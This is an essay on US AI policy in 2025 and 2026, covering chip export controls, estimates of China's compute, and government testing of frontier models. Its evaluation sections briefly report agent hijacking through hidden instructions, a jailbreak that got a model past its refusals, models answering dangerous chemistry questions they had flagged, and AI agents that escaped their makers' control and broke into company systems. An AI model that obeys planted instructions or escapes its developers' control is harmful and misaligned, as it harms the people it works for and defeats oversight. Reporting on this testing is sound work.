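BIS issued its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They applied only to chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered versions of the A100 and H100 for China with the same computing speed but slower connections. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS dropped the condition on connection speed and added the thresholds for dense chips, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

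In its last days, the Biden administration went much further. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with terms that varied by country. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Industry and several allies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

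In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, but it relented in July. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, as the think tank Institute for Progress noted. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the H200 the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. The chip has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

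BIS carried out the decision in January 2026 by changing how it reviews license applications, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions include testing before each shipment leaves the United States and checks on the customer. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American users. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), some researchers thought this limit could still let Chinese buyers buy just under a million H200s.

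Far fewer H200s have reached mainland China. Erich Grunewald, an analyst of chip smuggling, estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that about 40,000 entered between the December decision and November 2026.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months to sell more chips to China. Policy tightened again that month, when BIS released a rule on renting that took effect on 19 November.

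The rule regulates renting indirectly. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that it requires a licence to supply chips to a data center if the supplier knows the center will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or the other listed places. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data center or across several that work as a unit. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the limit is low enough to catch any serious attempt. A Chinese company could still stay under the limit by spreading its work over unconnected data centers, though this would be much more awkward for training a large model than for running one.

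Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned, and it formally repeals most of the diffusion rule. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Advocates who had spent years getting to know BIS staff could not assume that BIS still made these decisions.

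In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (2026), Doni Bloomfield and Jeff Gordon offer a good explanation for the reversals. During the Cold War, the government was the main source of money for American technology companies. It paid for 65 percent of the country's research and development in 1960, and companies had little wish to anger it over lost sales to the Soviet Union. By 2024 its share had fallen to 19 percent. Nvidia reports no revenue from prime federal contracts, while Chinese orders made up over a fifth of its sales in 2022. Strict controls therefore hurt companies that have good reason to lobby against them, and presidents give way. Bloomfield and Gordon propose compensating the companies with tax credits, which they admit looks like a handout to some of the world's richest firms.

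The controls have lasted better than this history suggests. The 4,800 threshold has survived a change of president, and the foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide. The Trump administration mostly left the list alone and changed which licences it would grant. But licensing changes alone can completely alter the controls' effect, because a president can replace a near-ban with exports of a million chips without a vote in Congress.

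### From fewer chips to safer AI

Advocates who support the controls on safety grounds expect them to make AI models safer indirectly. They argue that Chinese developers with fewer advanced chips will build powerful models more slowly, giving American developers a longer lead. The American developers will then use part of that lead for tests and safety research that a company with a rival close behind would be tempted to skip.

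This is somewhat ironic, because Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly to make officials less attached to a technological lead. Any benefit to safety depends on how Americans use the lead.

Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to an essay by Zilan Qian, argues that existential risk rises as more parties control powerful AI, and that chip controls keep the number of parties small, much as nuclear non-proliferation does. This version of the argument does not require anyone to slow down, and I think it is the better one for someone worried about misuse. But open-weight models weaken it, because anyone can download them. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. Chip controls may delay a Chinese laboratory that would have released such a model, but once the model is out, they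 can only limit how many copies people run.

Silicon Ranch also concedes that current frontier models seem well short of dangerous, so it is not clear that safety requires stopping Chinese companies from building them. The essay would ban chip sales but let those companies rent computing power broadly, with some monitoring for dangerous work. The owner of a rented chip can watch for suspicious use and cut it off, while the US government cannot shut off a smuggled chip. American policy before November 2026 was fairly close to this, allowing rental but without the monitoring, and the new rule takes the opposite approach.

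### How much compute China has

Analysts usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated processing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to count compute by location. It reports that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts compute by owner instead. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had fallen over time.

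The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Even the top of that range is slightly below the roughly 5 million that Google alone held at the end of 2025, so China has far less compute than the United States. This comparison does not show how much less China would have if everyone obeyed the rules.

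In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Epoch blended a supply-side estimate of about 530,000 with a demand-side estimate of about 700,000. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sold.

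The largest source of uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch used 25 percent as its central guess, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent. Its final range therefore runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling is a significant supplement to China's legal supply and domestic production at the low end of that range, and larger than both combined at the high end. Under the central estimate, smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's compute.

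Trade statistics provide some evidence of smuggling that does not depend on indictments. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Misreporting could account for some of the gap, but smuggling servers through Malaysia would also produce one.

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from renting. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented capacity in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the missing chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Grunewald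 considers the evidence of smuggling weaker than the evidence of renting.

Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over servers that allegedly went to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion of equipment, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. OBON, a company in Bangkok, reportedly received the servers. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-center power, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

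In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, of acquiring servers with advanced Nvidia chips and using such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios also accused the company of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. It disputes separate Chinese financing documents indicating that it rents banned servers inside China.

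Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. Cassia King argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity would raise China's total compute by over 60 percent. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's compute.

If that is right, perfect enforcement would cost Chinese developers nearly half their compute, though American companies would have many times as much as Chinese developers either way. The first step of the argument, that controls leave China with fewer chips, is well supported. The November rule targets one of the two largest leaks in the controls.

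### Whether Chinese developers slowed down

The best evidence that a lack of chips slows development comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Citing anonymous sources, it reports that Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November 2026, but the new rule might delay it until 2027.

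Moonshot's figure is a forecast, and it assumes a total cut-off that may never happen. Z.AI was already late before the rule took effect, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, a commercial measure unrelated to export controls. Both companies might also have reasons to exaggerate how much the rule will hurt them, or to blame it for their own problems. Still, a developer with years of practice at working around chip controls expects to slow down this much without rented chips, which suggests that access to them matters.

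On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covers a Stanford report that puts the difference in scores between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. These findings are compatible, because scores can be close even when the follower needs months to catch up.

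Neither figure measures the effect of the controls. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls took effect, so it doesn't include the gap before them. Chinese developers also had legal access to fairly good chips for much of that time, first the versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections and then the H20. The American lead could well have been several months even without controls.

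The United States has had a compute advantage over China of ten to one or more, but its AI models have led by only seven months. Distillation and published research let a follower copy much of what the leader discovers, and a single model needs only part of a country's chips. China's chip shortage may matter more for research and deployment. Feith told the Senate that scale also lets developers run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. A Chinese laboratory might match an American model within months and still be unable to serve as many customers or run as many AI agents on research.

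For an advocate worried about loss of control, limiting how many AI systems a country can run could turn out to be the most useful effect of the controls. If AI systems come to do much of the work of improving AI, the number a country can run will matter more than it does now. But this is a prediction about the future effects of a chip shortage, so it can't count as a result the controls have already achieved.

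### What American developers do with a lead

The last step of the argument has the least evidence. No published study seems to show an American company delaying a release, running an extra round of tests or taking any other safety measure because of its lead over China. Silicon Ranch gives no such example either.

There is also reason to doubt that companies would use the time this way. If every frontier model is American, the company closest behind an American leader is usually American too, and chip controls do not slow it down. A developer that is seven months ahead of China but a few weeks ahead of a competitor in the same city has only those few weeks to spare.

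A government could get around this by making all American developers slow down together, and a lead over China would make that easier to defend politically. This is probably the strongest safety case for the controls, and it means they complement domestic rules like those in the FRONTIER Act. But officials who value the lead for its own sake may resist any domestic rule that would reduce it.

### Whether the controls helped Chinese industry

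Critics argue that the controls, by making chips scarce, led Chinese developers to use them more efficiently and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Plenty of evidence supports them. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least nominally. Federal Reserve researchers, cited by Bloomfield and Gordon, found that Chinese firms filled the gaps by turning to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. In November 2026 Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

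Huawei has also adapted its hardware. Its individual chips are weak, so it connects more of them. One of its systems joins 384 chips, while a comparable Nvidia rack has 72. Because high-bandwidth memory is scarce, one version of Huawei's newest chip uses cheaper, slower memory. Huawei recommends that version for a stage of running models where memory speed matters less.

Defenders reply that China should be compared with what it would have been without controls, not with what it was in 2022. Beijing was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before the first rule. Chinese developers would have wanted efficient methods anyway, because such methods get more out of any number of chips. Without controls, they would have had both those methods and Nvidia's best chips.

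Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and that Huawei will produce 880,000, less than 4 percent as much. If Chinese customers still accounted for a fifth of Nvidia's sales, as they did in 2022, they would be getting roughly 4.6 million H100-equivalents this year, more than five times Huawei's output. The real figure might be lower, since the 2022 share included chips for other purposes and Beijing might have discouraged imports anyway. But the controls would have to have sped up Huawei's growth enormously to leave China with more AI chips than it would have had without them.

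Huawei's production also favours the defenders' case. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that Chinese factories could make processor dies, the silicon at the heart of a chip, in very large numbers if they gave Huawei enough capacity. Memory is harder to supply. Epoch found that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, much of it from stockpiles that Huawei built up before the rules or in spite of them. Epoch expects Huawei to use up that stock in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

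Controls on equipment have a similar effect. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, Huawei's manufacturer fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's does. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei's chips delayed training at DeepSeek, one of China's best-known laboratories. Epoch argues in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

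The objection is stronger over a longer period. Epoch expects Nvidia to supply 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories catch up. Lost sales could also reduce American companies' investment in research, as Bloomfield and Gordon argue, although other buyers currently want nearly every advanced chip that Nvidia can supply. Even so, Epoch does not expect Huawei to close the gap before 2030, when Huawei's chips should still be three to four years behind.

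Washington could shrink the gap much sooner by allowing more chip sales to China. An H200 performs arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the roughly one million H200s that the January 2026 policy might allow would give China more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes this year.

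## Government testing of AI models

Chip controls do not restrict what American developers build at home. The first federal rule aimed at those developers came from President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, and it only required them to supply information.

### The reporting rule of 2023

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the president could direct industry toward military needs. Part of the Act lets the government demand information about industrial capacity, and anyone who willfully refuses can be fined $10,000 or imprisoned for a year. BIS had long used this power to survey defense suppliers, but it had not been applied to AI developers before.

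The rule covered any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That was about five times what outside analysts think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the day. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors later chose the same threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the rule's threshold was only 10²³. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

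Companies could release a model without waiting for the government to respond, and the order gave Commerce no power to stop a release if the results were alarming. The department began collecting information in early 2024. BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports that September, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order.

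A defense law put a duty on American frontier developers within a year of ChatGPT's release, nearly two years before California enacted SB 53. This is decent evidence for the policy-leverage defense, at least on speed, but the duty lasted less than fifteen months.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same week as the order and put it inside NIST, the standards agency. NIST has no power to punish AI companies, so the institute needed their consent to test their models. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

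Britain had started earlier. Its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At the end of 2024, AISI published pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It ran the o1 evaluation jointly with the Americans.

Much of the American institute's security role predates Trump's return. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 made the institute the government's main contact for developers who wanted voluntary testing. It gave some classified work to the NSA, which would test whether models could help with cyberattacks, and to the Department of Energy, which would look at nuclear and radiological risks. A month later the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together experts on AI and national security from several agencies.

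According to NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 at Trump's direction. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, and promised that the new center would hold commercial AI to national-security standards.

Much of the work carried over. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, lists guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers among the renamed center's tasks. The administration's priorities appear in the mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the center was given in autumn 2026. Evaluators are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They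 are also to compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

The body that tests American models for dangers now also has instructions to protect their developers from foreign regulators, which would have been an odd task for a safety institute.

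### How a test works

On 5 May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the new administration. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements.

Developers give CAISI access to a model before its public release, after it, or both. They often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a public chatbot refuses many dangerous requests and evaluators want to know what it could do for someone who got around the refusals.

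Evaluators also need good questions that were not in the model's training data. Scale AI built DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, for this purpose under a research agreement with the center and released it on 28 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. Experts put together 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Most earlier chemistry benchmarks used openly harmful requests, but these questions could come from an honest chemist or from someone making a weapon. Scale keeps the data private so that developers cannot train models on it.

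Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent. The research lead, Madhu Sehwag, was surprised that models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Sehwag's team had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

Other tests need an environment where the model can act. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. One task was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.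 The strongest American models, with their safeguards off, reached step 28.5 on average. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so success shows that a model can attack small, poorly protected systems it already has access to.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This matters for tests about weapons, because a realistic question can itself contain secrets. Staff from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

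The results go to the government, and NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". If evaluators find something dangerous, they can tell the company and other agencies, but CAISI cannot order a delay. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a release, but Congress has not passed it.

The public may learn nothing from the government's tests of AI models. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The center has still published some research since then, although some news reports have said that it stopped altogether. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, the Kimi K3 report followed two weeks later, and NIST has since put out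 draft guidance on measuring how much help a model gives its user. But the assessments published since June are of Chinese models, and the text of the Kimi K3 report mostly mentions American models as an unnamed group that Kimi K3 failed to match.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. Because anyone could download the weights, the evaluators ran it on their own rented cloud chips and did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. They first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure they had set the model up properly. They then gave it nine benchmarks in five fields, including these:

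| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
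| Overall score | | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model and Opus 4.6 an Anthropic one. The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The evaluators estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. They put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 is 460 points below GPT-5.5, so its odds on any given task are about 14 times lower. If GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 should solve it about 7 percent of the time.

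By this measure, DeepSeek V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. That gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate of how far Chinese models lag on average. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI's result deserves more trust than DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the scores, and two of the benchmarks were not public. The large gaps are on benchmarks that DeepSeek's report left out, as one would expect if DeepSeek had picked tests that favored its model or trained the model to do well on well-known ones.

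The eight-month figure depends partly on how CAISI weighted the tests. Each field counts equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so those two benchmarks make up two-fifths of the result. DeepSeek V4 did badly on both, and CAISI estimated its hacking score from a sample of the tasks. The model came close to the American models or beat some of them in mathematics and science, so a measure weighted mostly toward scientific ability would show a smaller gap.

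The evaluation is mainly about competition with China. It helps officials judge whether chip controls are working, but apart from the hacking test, it provides little evidence about whether DeepSeek V4 is dangerous.

CAISI's first DeepSeek report, from September 2025, contains more findings on safety. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow the hidden instructions. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, the DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

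Lutnick presented the 2025 report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. It is reasonable to worry that the center's staff felt pressure to produce such findings. The 2026 report is slight evidence against this, since it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### The order of June 2026

Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, after postponing it in May (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). The order (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the level of ability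 at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The public might wait much longer, since the 30 days come before this limited release. The May draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*.

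The NSA's new power is limited. A designation makes a model eligible for early government access, but the developer can refuse to provide it, whereas Biden's order compelled companies to report. The new order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

Lawyers nevertheless advised their clients to take the order seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates significant institutions. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules, and says the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. A company that sells to the Pentagon, or expects to need the government's goodwill, might find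 it awkward to refuse.

Commerce has a smaller role than it had in 2023. The order requires the three lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the head of NIST, and does not mention CAISI. CAISI's mission is now to lead unclassified evaluations. This resembles the division of labour in Biden's 2024 memorandum, except that the classified side now also decides which models are covered.

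The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. A detailed hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. Neither reason explains why the government would hide the voluntary framework itself.

Morrison Foerster calculated that the deadline was 1 August (*Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). On 3 August the White House said that the framework was ready, but it did not release the document, disclose the metrics or say when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The announcement came weeks after AI agents had escaped their makers' control and broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on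 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen the order. It argued that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on "institutional faith". Outsiders had to rely largely on such faith because they could not check whether any company had joined the framework or what the tests had found.

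### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with them instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". In early November the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

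An executive order issued with the accord directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed, though the legal definition of the technology stayed the same. CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes its purpose as ensuring "that America continues to lead the World" and protecting the interests of all Americans. It has four leaders, whom Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) lists:

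- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Half come from the security agencies, and none come from the Commerce Department, where the government's testers work.

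Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked leaders of the government's AI testing center to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Some critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think the center might gain prominence and money. The arrangement could produce either result, and outsiders would struggle to tell which, an uncomfortable prospect for advocates who helped build support for government testing.

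### Staff and money

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. The Associated Press calls the center "tiny" and reports departures, but gives no headcount. AISI has reported having more than 100 technical staff.

The two institutes appear much closer in the number of tests they have run. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. Longterm Wiki, summarising AISI's review of 2025, says the British institute had tested over 30 frontier systems in two years. These figures count different things, since an institute can evaluate one system several times. They also do not show how thorough each evaluation was, and running a model through nine benchmarks takes far less work than spending weeks trying to break its safeguards.

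CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and the center has again had no permanent head since Chris Fall resigned in July. A company seeking a lasting arrangement would have had trouble knowing whom to negotiate with.

### Whether a test has changed a release

Government tests have led companies to change their products. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of whatever the agent had access to. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. Around the same time Anthropic said that attacks by American and British government testers had led it to redesign some of its safeguards.

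These safety improvements are the best results of testing, but the companies had every reason to make them, because a flaw that lets strangers take over a customer's computer is bad for business. The harder case is a model that works well and that customers want, but that would be dangerous to release. The company's interests may then conflict with the public's, and a voluntary system works only if the company puts the public's first.

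The public does not know whether an American government test has ever delayed or stopped a release in that situation. NIST's remark about unreleased models is not evidence that one has, because a company may hold back a model over cost or timing, or because the model is unfinished. The model shutdown of June 2026 does not count either, because it withdrew models that people were already using. A developer that delayed a launch after a confidential warning might never say so.

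Testing lets government experts examine some American models early and tell the developers what they find. It does not block a model's release, which some advocates wanted it to do. It does reach the companies that chip controls miss, though its official focus on hacking and weapons leaves out many other harms.

### What the security label did for the institute

Ball reported that some Republicans had wanted to disband the institute, but it survived. Defenders of the security route can plausibly say that its work on weapons and cyberattacks saved it. Lutnick removed "safety" from its name but kept national security in its mission. MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

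MacKenzie, however, attributed the center's survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. Industry wanted the center because it gives companies one place in the government to deal with and cannot fine them. OpenAI has since urged policymakers to give the center more money.

The revocation of the 2023 reporting rule also suggests that the security label may not have been enough to protect the institute. The rule had a stronger claim to that label, since it rested on a defense law and covered models that might help build weapons, but Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. The most obvious difference is that the rule required companies to report, while the institute's testing was voluntary. This is only one comparison, and the rule was part of an order that Republicans disliked for many other reasons. But the comparison suggests that the institute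 survived partly because it was harmless to the companies whose models it tested.

The label probably mattered more for what the institute became. An administration that disliked AI regulation could still use a center that measured Chinese models and checked American ones for hacking ability. Those uses led to agreements with three more developers and a steady flow of evaluations. They also made it easier to justify moving the most sensitive decisions to the NSA and keeping results from the public. Advocates had wanted officials who understood the models, and to some extent they got them, but in August 2026 members of Congress were asking why they could no longer read the officials' findings.

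## The annual defense bill as a vehicle for AI policy

Trump ended the 2023 reporting rule and reopened chip sales to China without a vote in Congress. Advocates who wanted more lasting rules needed a statute, but most bills in Congress fail because they never get floor time. The defense bill does get floor time, and Congress has passed one every year since 1961, as Smith notes in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

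The NDAA sets policy and recommends spending levels, while separate appropriations bills provide the money. Congress still treats it as urgent, partly because the legal authority for some military bonuses and construction projects would expire without it, and partly because few members want to defend a no vote to constituents who live near an army base. Sponsors of unrelated bills take advantage of this by attaching them to the NDAA. The final text for fiscal 2027, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is 4,110 pages long and includes a State Department bill, an intelligence bill, a water-projects bill and the Fix Our Forests Act.

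A measure attached to the annual defense bill never has to win a majority by itself. Its sponsors have to persuade a fairly small number of people to include it and then keep any of them from removing it.

### How a measure gets in

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips, is a good example because it went through nearly every stage in 2026.

The armed services committees of the House and Senate each write their own version of the NDAA. The House committee approved its version late on 4 June, after hard arguments over the war in Iran and Pentagon procurement, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). A provision that the chairman supports can go into the text from the start, and other members can offer amendments. But other committees have jurisdiction over chip exports, so the sponsors of AI OVERWATCH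 had already taken it to House Foreign Affairs, which approved it in January by 42 votes to 2.

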